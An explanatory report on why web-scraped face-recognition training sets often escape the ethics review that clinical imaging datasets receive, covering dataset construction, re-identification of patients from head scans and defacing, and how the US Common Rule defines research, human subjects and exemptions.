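# Why face image datasets often escape the ethics review that medical images receive

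## What are face-recognition training sets, clinical imaging sets and ethics review?

A face-recognition training set is a collection of face photographs grouped by person. Engineers use it to teach software to tell people apart, for instance to unlock a phone, check a traveller against a passport photo or search a police file for a suspect. A clinical imaging dataset is a collection of scans or photographs that hospitals made for patient care or medical research, and that researchers reuse to study disease or train diagnostic software. Both consist of pictures of people's bodies, and many of those people have probably never heard of the project. Hospital images usually go through an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people, before anyone trains software on them, but face photographs from the web often do not.

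### How a face set is built

Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019. Researchers made many of the early ones by photographing people under controlled lighting, and the accompanying papers often recorded the subjects' consent. These photo shoots were slow and expensive, so from 2007 onwards researchers turned to the web, where images of faces cost almost nothing and showed a wide range of poses and lighting.

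In *WebFace260M*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021) detail the modern method of building a face-recognition training set. They started with about 4 million names from the film database IMDb and from Freebase, a public database of facts. They ran a Google image search for each name and saved 25 to 200 pictures in a separate folder, about 265 million images in total. Software then found the face in each picture (the largest one, if there were several) and aligned it to a standard position. This left about 260 million faces.

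The folders needed cleaning because a search for one actor also brings up other people, and two names can lead to the same person. The team ran an existing face-recognition network over every folder and kept only the largest cluster of matching faces in each. They merged folders whose average faces were nearly identical. When two folders were less similar but still suspiciously close, they deleted the smaller one. Then they trained a better network on the cleaned photographs and used it to clean the original 260 million again, for three rounds in all. The result was 42 million faces of 2 million people, about 21 photographs each, with an estimated error rate under 10%.

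No human checked most of those labels. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, call such labels "pseudo-labels" and add that the people in web-scraped sets, whose images are copied automatically from websites, may never have given explicit consent. After the download, nearly all the work goes into sorting each face into the right folder, because of how the training works.

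### From folders to embeddings

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. *FaceNet* (2015), by Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin of Google, used 128 numbers per face. These numbers serve as the coordinates of a point, and the network is trained to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart.

To get there, the Google team fed the network three photographs at a time: an anchor *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. Writing *f* for the network, training pushes towards

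‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The squared distance between two photographs of the same person should be smaller, by at least 0.2, than the squared distance from one of them to a photograph of a stranger. The training procedure makes a small adjustment to the network only when a triplet of photographs fails this condition. The team trained the network on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people.

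To compare two new faces, the software measures the distance between their embeddings and treats them as the same person if it falls below a cut-off. Distances run from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite), and a cut-off of 1.1 correctly classified every pair in the paper's illustration. The network can do this for people who were not in the training set, which makes it useful to a phone maker or a police force.

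Most newer systems instead assign each person in the training set a direction in the space of embeddings, and train the network to place each photograph near its own person's direction and away from everyone else's. During training, the popular ArcFace method treats each photograph as further from its own person's direction than it really is, by adding a fixed angle. This pushes the network to place photographs of the same person closer together. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) used an added angle of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, on a subset of the WebFace collection with roughly 4 million images of 205,990 people.

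Either way, the engineer has to know which photographs show the same person. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *LAFS*, trained a network without this information. They used a million photographs, one per person, and treated each as its own class. The network scored exactly 50% on three standard tests, which is no better than chance because half the pairs in each test match. The same type of network trained on 4 million photographs grouped by person scored between 97.7% and 99.8%.

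That comparison is a bit unfair because the grouped set was also larger, and other results in the paper make the contrast less stark. An older type of network still learned something from one photograph each of a tenth of the people in the 4-million set, scoring 27 out of 100 on a harder benchmark. It scored 42 with two photographs per person, 68 with ten, and 89 with all the available photographs. More photographs per person also means more photographs overall, so grouping doesn't explain all of the improvement. Sun and colleagues also reached 88.6% on the easiest test by first having a network learn on its own from ungrouped faces, but the part of that system that locates facial features had itself been trained on face recognition.

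General-purpose image models are a further partial exception. According to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), they identify faces well above chance without face-specific training, but they do worse than dedicated face networks, especially on difficult photographs. Good recognition has so far still required folders of face photos.

Removing identity from a face-recognition training set destroys its use. The names can go, because a network trains just as well on a folder called "person 40217" as on one called "Jane Smith". But the network still needs visible faces, grouped by person. Blurring the faces leaves it nothing to learn from, and mixing images between folders teaches it the wrong thing.

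Synthetic faces are a possible alternative to photographs of real people, but the generators that make them learned from real photographs. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Real Faces* that the best set of synthetic faces gave 95.67% accuracy, against 94.70% for a well-known set of real ones. Synthetic images still have to be grouped by person. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* that a set with only one image per invented person cannot even be used to test whether software matches two photographs of one face. In *Have I Seen You?* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues examined eleven recognisers trained on synthetic faces and, in six cases, identified a real dataset used to train the generator.

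Face embeddings are less anonymous than their form, a row of numbers, suggests. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* that one simple formula, which takes seconds to compute, translates face embeddings into a form that an ordinary image generator accepts. The resulting pictures matched the original photograph on 76 to 83% of traits such as beard, glasses and age band, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces. The pictures were only rough likenesses because they did not preserve the fine details of identity. For well-known people, though, the same method could also produce a name.

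Being in the training set also seems to make a person somewhat easier to recognise. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, tested how well a leading open-source system could pick people out of a gallery of a million distractor faces. It correctly identified 79.7% of photographs of people it had trained on and 75.7% of those of other people. Most of the gap came from the women in the sample (81% against 74%); for men it was just over one percentage point.

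### How a clinical set is built

A hospital scan is labelled with the patient's name from the start, because mixing up two patients can be fatal. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archive, nearly always in a file format called DICOM. Each file has a header with numbered fields for details such as the patient's name and the examination date. Scanner manufacturers also add their own private fields. Some identifying text is in the picture itself, "burned onto" the image, as *The Scottish Medical Imaging Archive* describes it.

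According to the same paper, these archives are poorly suited to research. A doctor can easily call up every image of one patient, but a researcher can't call up every scan with a certain slice thickness. Several organisations may also have to approve reuse of the images.

*PediCXR*, a set of chest X-rays of children, is a fairly ordinary clinical imaging set. Researchers exported more than 10,000 X-rays, taken in 2020 and 2021, from the archive of a children's and maternity hospital in Phu Tho, Vietnam. They removed identifying details, then discarded unusable files, such as adult X-rays and images of other body parts, and labelled the rest using purpose-built software. The hospital's ethics board approved the project and waived the consent requirement.

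Removing identifying details, or de-identification, is fiddly. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) recommends always removing direct identifiers from both the header and the picture. Replacement values have to be consistent, so that two files from one patient carry the same made-up number, and the files must still open in medical software. Some personal details may have to stay. For example, a PET scan, which measures how tissue takes up a tracer, is hard to quantify without facts about the patient's body, but those facts could help somebody identify the patient.

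Even so, a network that learns to spot pneumonia needs only the X-ray and the label "pneumonia". The made-up patient number helps with bookkeeping, such as keeping one child's X-rays from turning up in both the training data and the test, but the network is not learning to tell that child from another. If the hospital lost the list linking numbers to names, the set would be just as useful for this purpose. Someone might still be able to trace a cleaned scan back to its patient, but the training does not depend on that.

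### What an ethics board does

Ethics boards exist to protect the people that researchers study. In the United States, these boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs) and work under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Each IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The members check that the researchers have kept risks low, that the likely benefit justifies the remaining risks, that participants are chosen fairly, and that the study has privacy safeguards. They also check how the researchers will get consent, meaning that each person learns what the study involves and freely agrees to take part.

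A project can meet this system in four ways.

- It can fall outside the rules altogether, because it does not count as research on human subjects in the legal sense or because the Common Rule does not reach the people doing it. No board then has to look at it, although many universities want their own staff to confirm the point.
- It can be exempt. This is research on people, but of a kind that the Common Rule frees from most of its requirements, such as many anonymous surveys of adults. Usually somebody at the institution still decides that the exemption applies, and a few categories call for a limited look at privacy safeguards.
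- It can get expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members handle the project without a meeting. This is for work on a federal list that poses minimal risk, roughly no more than daily life or a routine check-up does. These reviewers can approve a project or ask for changes, but they cannot reject it.
- It can go to full review, where the board meets, discusses the project and votes.

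Somebody has often looked at a project labelled "exempt", although the word suggests otherwise. A project that the rules don't cover may have had no outside scrutiny, even though its authors broke no rule.

Approval does not always require consent, because a board can grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers use people's data without asking them. Under the Common Rule, it may do so if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the rights or welfare of the people concerned. Research that reuses old scans is a likely candidate, since finding thousands of former patients may be nearly impossible.

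*Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* used MRI scans from several hospitals to train or test the same kind of software, but the consent arrangements differed. In Aachen, the board waived consent because the scans were anonymous. In Zurich, consent was waived because the scans were both anonymous and old. The Cambridge scans came from two clinical trials whose participants had all consented. For scans from Duke University, consent was "not required, as the data are publicly available", which is not quite the same as waiving it.

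When an ethics committee waives consent for a medical imaging study, the patients are not asked for permission, just as strangers are not asked when their photographs are scraped into a face dataset. But the committee has considered whether that is acceptable for the patients, and it could have refused.

### Three meanings of "less regulated"

It is tempting to say that face data are simply less regulated than medical data. That runs together three questions, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another:

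1. Does anyone review the project?
2. Are the people asked?
3. Is access to the data limited?

Medical imaging sets combine ethics review, consent and public release in different ways. *Radiomics dataset from chest CT of clinically healthy adults*, by Bedei and Ostrovskyy, had approval from a university ethics committee in Ukraine and did not need the patients' consent. The approval did not allow them to distribute the scans, so they released only tables of measurements. *Cov-caldas*, a Colombian set of chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, was also produced under an ethics committee. When admitted, patients agree to the use of their anonymised data, and the set was designed for free access by anyone, for any purpose.

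Face sets also vary in consent and access. Raji and Fried note that the people pictured in a US government test in 2000 were unpaid volunteers who had been told the purpose and had agreed. Other sets could be downloaded directly and showed adults who had never consented. Some sets were less open and required a formal request and signed terms of use. However, *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) observes that creators cannot enforce a research-only condition once others hold a copy. Controlled access, where somebody reviews each identified applicant's request before sharing anything, is a stronger limit, but it also becomes hard to enforce once the data have been shared.

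Consent does not fully explain the difference, because much medical image research also goes ahead without it. The two fields differ more in whether an ethics board reviews the work. A hospital team training software to recognize pneumonia does not need the patients' identities, yet it will commonly go to an ethics board, even if only to request a waiver of consent. A team training software to tell people apart has to sort its photographs by identity, and teams have done this with photographs of millions of people found through a search engine, often without ethics review.

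## Which identifies a person more easily, a face photograph or a medical scan?

A face photograph identifies a person more easily than a medical scan does, by a wide margin when the search covers more than a few hundred people. Head scans that still include the face come closest. In a small group, software can match such a scan to a photograph nearly every time. Most other scans don't show the face, and tracing them to a person takes a different kind of evidence.

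### Searching millions of photographs

A picture identifies someone only if there is something to compare it with. For face photographs, this is usually a gallery of photographs with names attached, such as a police file or a visa database. In a one-to-many search, software compares a new photograph with each one in the gallery and returns the closest matches.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of these searches, and companies from many countries submit software to it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* describes a main collection of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST's research office decided that this testing was not human subjects research, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020).

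Facial recognition software can miss a person who is in the gallery or return a match for somebody who isn't. Engineers can trade one error for the other by changing how close a match has to be. NIST's ranking therefore holds false matches at 3 in 1,000 searches and compares how often systems miss people, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*.

The Japanese company NEC (2019) reported an error rate of 0.5% for face recognition searches in a gallery of 12 million people. A little over four years later, it announced an accuracy of 99.88%, or an error rate of 0.12% (NEC, 2024). CIOL's *NEC Face Recognition Ranks First in NIST Accuracy Testing* reports a rate of 0.07% by March 2025, or 7 failures in 10,000 searches.

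The leaders have changed since then. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in all the mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It had also cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, though it published no error rates. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between companies are narrowing. A month later a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply in the rankings, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026).

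These searches are also quick. The American company ROC (2025) says its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

Mugshots are fairly easy for face recognition software to match because the person faces the camera in decent light, but webcam pictures also work well. In one NIST test, software from the company Keyless searched 1.6 million mugshots for people shown in webcam pictures and ranked the right person first 99.93% of the time. That result placed eleventh, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

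Replacing the name on a folder of face photographs with a number does little to protect the person pictured from anyone who has a large collection of named face photographs and decent face recognition software.

### Rebuilding a face from a head scan

An MRI scan of the brain usually captures the skin as well. Software can trace the outer surface of the head through the slices and draw it in three dimensions. The result looks a bit like a plaster bust. It has no hair or skin colour, but it shows the shape of the nose, brow and chin.

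In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, tested whether face-recognition software could match these busts to photographs. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes the experiment. The Mayo team rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from their MRI scans, made ten photograph-like pictures of each, and used them to train Microsoft's commercial face-recognition service, Azure, to recognise each volunteer. Then they gave it five ordinary photographs of each person, added up its confidence scores for each of the 84 rebuilt faces, and ranked the faces by total score.

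The correct scan came first for 70 of the 84 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80 of them (95%). Guessing would put the correct scan first about 1% of the time. In a 2021 follow-up with 157 people and a newer version of the software, the match rate on intact scans rose to 97%. An earlier experiment by another team, which used Google's 2009 Picasa photo software on faces rebuilt from CT scans, had a match rate of 27.5%. The scans and volunteers differed, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but better recognition software probably explains much of the rise.

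Because Microsoft has since restricted access to its face-recognition service, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, tested what somebody could do with free software. They took iPad photographs of 182 people, aged 30 to over 90, taking part in a Mayo Clinic study of ageing. They cropped the photographs loosely around the head and turned them black and white, to look more like the MRI scans. They made 81 pictures from each scan, with different camera angles and lighting.

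Two general-purpose programs, which look for matching details in any pair of images, matched nobody correctly. Two free face-recognition packages matched 51–55% of people to the correct scan. Adding a support vector machine, a standard method for learning to sort examples into classes, raised that to 58–59%. The team compared this with a match rate of up to 98% for Microsoft's software, but that figure came from earlier work, so the comparison is somewhat imprecise. Still, someone with no budget or special access could have picked out the right scan more than half the time.

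The Mayo team repeated the experiment with combined PET and CT scans and found lower but "still-concerning" match rates, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Speakers at that workshop also asked whether a head scan is legally a "comparable image" to a full-face photograph under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US rule on patient information.

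The closest comparison is between the Mayo result of 97% for scans and the Keyless result of 99.93% for photographs. Both measure how often the right person ranked first, with no minimum score for a match. But the Mayo software chose among only 157 people, about one ten-thousandth as many as the Keyless software. The Mayo volunteers also posed for the researchers' photographs, whereas a stranger trying to identify a scan would more likely have to use pictures from social media, perhaps taken years before or after the scan.

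### How well defacing works

Defacing means removing or blurring the facial surface in a head scan before sharing it. The Mayo team's 2021 study tested three free programs that do this. They stopped the software from rebuilding a face in most cases, but not all:

| Defacing program | Scans with part of a face left | Scans matched after defacing | Scans matched after filling in an average face |
|---|---|---|---|
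| mri_deface | 11% | 10% | 33% |
| pydeface | 13% | 10% | 38% |
| fsl_deface | 3% | 3% | 28% |

The second and third columns are nearly the same, which suggests that defacing fails mainly when the program misses part of the face and works well otherwise.

The last column is more worrying. The team replaced the features removed from the defaced scans with an average face, a step called refacing, and the software then matched roughly a third of the scans. Face-recognition software generally has to detect a face before it can compare it with others. The average face probably lets the software detect a face and then use whatever real features the defacing program left, such as the forehead or the outline of the head.

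Two other tests had more reassuring results, though both were less demanding tests of the defacing programs. In *A comparative study between state‐of‐the‐art MRI deidentification and AnonyMI*, Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2021) showed 31 people a photograph and asked them to pick the matching head from four defaced scans. Another 24 people saw one defaced scan and tried to pick the matching photograph from four. Performance was close to chance with all three defacing methods. The participants didn't know the people pictured, however, and a relative or colleague might do better.

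The second test, summarised by Clunie and colleagues, comes from a group preparing scans from US cancer trials for release. The group tried several defacing programs, and all of them cut the re-identification rate to zero. However, it used a free face-recognition package because it found the conditions for using Microsoft's software too restrictive. Free packages recognised only about 60% of the intact scans in the Prakaashana experiment, so the group's result is weaker evidence than the Mayo figures.

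Defacing can also make a scan less medically useful. In the cancer group's early results, two programs that cut the face away greatly changed measurements of the organs that doctors try to spare during radiotherapy. One slices off everything beyond a flat plane, and the other removes a rectangular block containing the face and ears. A third program, Carina, fills the space with a mask of similar brightness and changed the measurements very little.

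*Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* (Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large study that shares its brain scans with other researchers, chose a method for disguising the faces in them. A committee considered 11 techniques and formally tested four, on 183 scans of 61 people. It chose mri_reface, which replaces the person's face and ears with an average version and was the only program tested that never altered the brain itself. In a second check on 100 people, one laboratory's measurements changed by less than 0.05% on average.

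ADNI also has trained staff check every defaced scan to confirm that the face is gone and the brain is untouched, and they redo any failures by hand. This should catch many of the leftover partial faces that the Mayo team's software matched, but a smaller project may not have the staff time.

Defacing a scan may protect a person's identity better if it also removes the ears. Two of the four programs that ADNI tested were more thorough partly because they did this. Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST's facial recognition research*, reports that trained forensic examiners can often identify a person from one or two facial features, and that they like to start with the ears. This finding is about human experts, and software may rely on other features. But a defaced scan with both ears intact still shows features that an expert could use to identify the person.

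### Why a bigger crowd makes matching harder

None of these scan experiments had more than 182 people to choose from. Jwa and colleagues argue that the match rates therefore overstate the risk in the real world, where the right person could be anyone in a city.

Suppose that each stranger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking more like the scan than the right person does. The software gets the answer right only if no stranger looks closer. With *n* strangers, the probability of that is

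0.999ⁿ

For a group of 157 people, 156 of them strangers, this comes to 86%. For a group of 6,500, it is about 0.15%. The software compares faces equally well in both cases, but the larger group has many more people who might happen to look similar.

Jwa and colleagues simulated how far the Mayo results would fall in a larger population, because no collection of paired photographs and scans is big enough to test this directly. They represented each imaginary person with 1,000 random numbers in place of facial features. They then copied each person, added random noise to the copy, and had a program match it to the nearest original. They adjusted the noise until the program succeeded about 10% of the time among 157 people, as in the Mayo experiment with scans defaced by pydeface. For scans refaced with an average face, they adjusted the noise to give a 38% success rate. Then they kept the noise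 the same and added more people.

The population sizes come from Pittsburgh, where a study recruiting adults aged 20 to 49 could have drawn on about 865,000 people. Knowing a participant's sex, race or narrower age range reduces the number of people the participant could be.

| People in the pool | Who they are | Defaced scans matched | Refaced scans matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | Size of the Mayo experiment | 9.6% | 37.6% |
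| 6,500 | Black women aged 25–29 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | Women aged 25–29 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 423,000 | Women aged 20–49 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 865,000 | All adults aged 20–49 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Between the first row and the last, each tenfold increase in the pool cuts the match rate to about a fifth of its previous value for defaced scans and about a third for refaced ones. The rate falls more slowly than under the formula above because the chance of confusion varies from copy to copy. Some noisy copies happen to be very close to the right person and are still the best match in a large pool.

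A match rate of 0.03% is about 260 times better than guessing among 865,000 people. But 9,997 out of 10,000 matches would be wrong, so it would be of little use to anyone trying to identify the person in a scan.

The real risk may be higher than the table shows. Brain-scan datasets typically give a participant's exact age, but the census figures for Pittsburgh come in five-year bands. If the 6,500 women in the second row were spread evenly over five ages, someone who knew the exact age would have only 1,300 candidates. For a group that size, interpolating between the first two rows gives a match rate of very roughly 2% for defaced scans and 16% for refaced ones. The simulation also counts only first-place matches, but someone could take the 50 closest faces and narrow them down with other information.

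The noise level also depends on the recognition software, and the Mayo team used software from 2021. In the NIST tests, the best systems find the right photograph among 12 million people nearly every time, so a large pool is no great obstacle when the match is good enough. Jwa and colleagues did not simulate intact head scans, which match far better than defaced ones. The match rate for intact scans would presumably fall more slowly as the pool grew, but nobody knows by how much.

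How much reassurance the simulation offers also depends on what the person trying to identify someone already knows. Clunie and colleagues distinguish between looking for a known person's scan in a study and the much harder task of looking for an anonymous scan's owner in the whole population.

Suppose an employer has a photograph of an employee and knows that the employee took part in a brain study with 157 participants. The employer needs to search only those 157 scans, however many people live in Pittsburgh. The Mayo figures apply more or less directly: 97% if the study released intact scans, about 10% if it used pydeface, and up to 38% if the employer has the skill to fill in the missing faces. Jwa's much lower figures are a better guide for someone who finds an unlabelled scan and wonders whose it is, because that person has to consider everyone who might have taken part.

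A match is less reliable if the employer only suspects that the person took part. In the 2019 Mayo experiment, every photograph had a matching scan in the set. If the person was never in the study, the software would still rank somebody's scan first, and the employer could mistake a stranger's diagnosis for the employee's.

### Scans without a face

Most medical images, such as chest or knee X-rays, can't be turned into a face. They can still be distinctive, because ribs and other bones differ in shape from person to person. In principle, a network could learn to tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, much as a face-recognition network does with photographs.

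Identifying the patient in an anonymous chest X-ray by matching requires another X-ray of the same patient with the name attached. A hospital or an insurer might have one, but a stranger almost certainly doesn't, whereas named photographs of people's faces are all over the web. The greater risk may be that a network that matches X-rays could link a patient's records in two public datasets, even if each dataset uses a different made-up number for the patient. Details that were harmless separately might then identify the person when combined.

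Medical images can identify patients through text and metadata, which defacing would not remove, even when nobody could recognise the body. Clunie and colleagues describe a publicly released image of a microscope slide in which the edge of the label still showed the patient's name and institution. Changing the contrast revealed other text that somebody had blacked out. They also describe a subtler risk, in which a scanner's serial number appears in a second dataset that names the hospital. Combined with the date of the image and a rare disease, that could leave very few possible patients.

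### What a match reveals

Matching a head scan to a person by their face requires a photograph of that person and face recognition software. The free packages in the Prakaashana experiment came with networks already trained on ordinary photographs. Good face recognition has so far depended on large collections of photographs grouped by person. So the face datasets that engineers gathered from the web, often without asking anyone, have also made it easier to identify hospital patients and research volunteers from their scans.

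A medical scan can become easier to identify long after a hospital has released it. A head scan that was fairly anonymous in 2009, when Picasa was the available tool, may be easy to match today even though the file hasn't changed. Microsoft's restrictions help a little, but nobody can recall free software that people have already downloaded.

How easily an image identifies someone is also separate from how sensitive it is. A face photograph mostly reveals who somebody is. It may show their rough age, a skin condition or where they were standing, but most people show their faces in public every day. A scan can reveal a tumour or a shrinking brain. Jwa and colleagues point out that datasets often include other information alongside scans, such as diagnoses, genetic data, psychiatric measures and family history. Anyone who matches a scan to a person may get that information too.

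A defaced brain scan is therefore hard to trace to a person, but tracing it can do a lot of harm. A face photograph is easy to trace and usually reveals little by itself. Its main danger is that someone can use it to find the same person in other records, such as a police gallery, camera footage or, if a hospital was careless, a set of brain scans.

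## How does US research law decide whether a dataset needs review?

Under US research law, whether a dataset needs review depends mostly on who supports the work and whether the information was private to begin with. How easily the data identify people matters much less, and for many datasets it is never considered. A web photograph with the person's name attached can fall outside the rules because anyone could have found it, while a chest scan that hardly anyone could trace gets closer attention because it came from a medical record.

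The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends asking, in order, whether a project is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt. If it isn't research or doesn't involve human subjects, the Common Rule does not apply and there is no need to consider exemptions. These questions arise only if the project is of a kind that the rule covers.

The text of the rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The rule is called "common" because many federal agencies adopted the same wording. For example, the Social Security Administration's exemptions, listed in *Exempt research*, match the HHS version except for the section numbers.

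### Who the rule covers

Section 46.101 covers research on people if a federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or regulates it. This includes research at private institutions, so a company with a research grant from the Department of Defense has to follow the rule. A company that funds its own research usually doesn't, however many people's photographs it collects.

The agencies can't close this gap by themselves. When they explained the last major revision in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), they acknowledged that they have no statutory authority to apply the rule directly to all research on people in the United States. They can, however, make compliance a condition of funding. In 2015 they proposed requiring institutions that took federal money for research on people to also follow the rule in many of their privately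 funded clinical trials.

They dropped the plan after receiving mixed comments. Some commenters thought it missed the real gap, which was institutions with no federal funding, and that Congress was the right body to fix it. The plan would not have reached face datasets because it covered only clinical trials, which assign people to something, such as a drug or a course of therapy, and measure the effect on their health.

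The agencies noted that almost all institutions already require board review of research without federal funding. A university lab with a private grant therefore probably still needs board review, but because of university policy rather than federal law. Some states also have their own rules, and Virginia's apply where the federal ones do not.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on human subjects for studies of the medical products it regulates, and it defines a human subject differently from the Common Rule. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring the two sets of rules closer together but never finalised the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Under the FDA's rules, a company testing software that reads CT scans may have to go through an ethics board even if it has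 no federal grant. Those rules don't cover face-recognition software for a phone or a police force, because it is not a medical product.

### What counts as research

Section 46.102 defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that scans a patient's chest to treat him is not doing research, and neither is a newspaper that prints a photograph of a politician. Research begins when someone reuses such pictures to learn something more general.

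Some people have argued that collecting data purely to train or check an algorithm doesn't meet this definition. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, considered this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted the argument only for algorithms that nobody will use beyond the original dataset. SACHRP compared building a tool for wider use to developing a laboratory test, and thought both should get the same oversight. On that view, training a face recogniser is research, since the aim is to recognise people who were not in the training set.

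The definition of research explicitly excludes a few activities, some of which matter for face recognition. It excludes collecting and analysing records by or for a criminal justice agency, if the law or a court authorises the work and it serves only criminal justice purposes. It also excludes authorised intelligence, defence and homeland security operations. A police force that assembles a gallery of mugshots to find suspects is therefore not doing research under this rule. A university lab that develops the search software and publishes how it works probably is, even if it expects police forces to use it.

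### Who counts as a human subject

A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through contact with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Students count as investigators, so a master's thesis can involve human subjects.

A human subject must be "living", so the definition excludes people who have died. These must include some of the film actors in a large face dataset, and they include some of the patients in any large set of old hospital scans.

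AI developers could argue from the words "about whom" that their datasets don't need review, since an engineer who trains a network on a million faces has no interest in any particular one. SACHRP asked whether images scraped from websites to characterise human faces are really "about" the people they show. It pointed out that someone could make the same argument about laboratory results collected to work out what a normal reading is.

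The committee rejected the question because it believed that the rule's drafters never intended anyone to ask it, and that asking it would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. The argument would be weak for face recognition anyway, because the engineer has to sort the photographs by person.

Contact means either an intervention, such as drawing blood or changing somebody's surroundings for the study, or an interaction, which includes any communication between investigator and subject. A researcher who invites people into a studio, explains the project and photographs them therefore has human subjects, even if their faces are already all over the web. Downloading photographs of the same people without telling them involves no contact, with the awkward result that not asking people first can help keep a project outside the rule.

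Without contact, everything depends on whether the information is private. The Code of Federal Regulations recognises two kinds of private information:

- Information about behaviour in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place".
- Information that a person has provided for specific purposes and "can reasonably expect will not be made public (e.g., a medical record)".

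The rule's only example of private information is thus the source of nearly every clinical imaging dataset. A portrait on a company's staff page or a press photograph of an actor fits neither description. Many other photographs are harder to classify. Someone who shares a picture with thirty friends has arguably provided it for a specific purpose and may reasonably expect it to stay among them. If one friend reposts it on a public page, a scraper can collect it even though the person's expectation was reasonable.

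Identifiability comes in only after this. Private information counts as identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is, if the person's identity "may readily be ascertained", or if the identity comes attached to the data. If the information isn't private, it can't be identifiable private information, even with a full name and home address. Assuming no contact with the people shown, there are four possibilities:

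| | The investigator knows or can readily find out who it is | The investigator can't readily find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Hospital scan with the patient's name: human subject | Hospital scan with a code the investigator can't decipher: no human subject |
| **Not private** | Named photograph on a public website: no human subject | Unnamed face in a published crowd photograph: no human subject |

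The named photograph identifies somebody far more reliably than the coded scan does, yet the two get the same result.

### When a hospital scan stops being identifiable

Whether private information is identifiable depends on who holds it. A radiologist who can look up the patient number has identifiable information, but an engineer with a copy of the same scan may not.

According to HHS, reusing coded data involves no human subjects if the investigators can't readily work out who the people are. Data is coded when a number or symbol replaces each person's name and somebody keeps a key linking the two. One way to keep the investigators from identifying people is for them to agree with whoever holds the key that they won't receive it until those people have died. No ethics board has to approve the agreement.

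However, anyone who helps conduct the research counts as an investigator. A hospital employee who only removes the names and hands over the files is not an investigator, but one who also interprets the results or becomes an author of the paper is. Many imaging projects need a radiologist to label the scans, and if that radiologist can also look up the patients, the project has human subjects.

An investigator may also discover a patient's identity by accident, or decide later that it is important to know. From then on the project involves human subjects and needs board review unless it is exempt.

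Under this standard, even a genome sequence does not count as readily identifiable once the name, address and other identifiers are removed, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the Federal Register, the agencies discussed techniques that could make anonymous data identifiable, and gave whole-genome sequencing as a likely example. They wrote that an investigator who holds data to which such a technique might apply has identifiable information only after applying the technique.

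By the same logic, a lab with an intact head scan and a face-recognition program would have nothing identifiable until it ran the program on the scan. That is hard to reconcile with the words "may readily be ascertained", since a free program can pick the right scan out of a small group more than half the time. A cautious board could well consider the scan identifiable even before the lab runs the program.

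### Reusing information without consent

A project with human subjects may still be exempt. The exemption that matters most for datasets is 46.104(d)(4), which covers the secondary use of identifiable private information or identifiable tissue samples without consent. Secondary use means research with information first collected for another purpose, and HHS includes information found on the internet. To qualify, a project needs to meet only one of four conditions.

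The simplest way to qualify for the exemption is for the information to be publicly available. The exemption is only needed for private information, but information can be both private and publicly available, as the reposted holiday picture shows. The agencies' examples in the Federal Register are archives in a public library, government records that anyone can request, and commercial data that anyone can get by paying a fee or registering. As written, the exemption applies regardless of who made the information public or whether the person concerned agreed.

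The agencies reasoned that board review of such research "would not reduce the risk". That is plausible for a historian reading public court files, but less convincing for a face-recognition training set, because the researchers create a sorted collection and a network trained to recognise faces, neither of which was public before. A reviewer could at least ask who will get copies.

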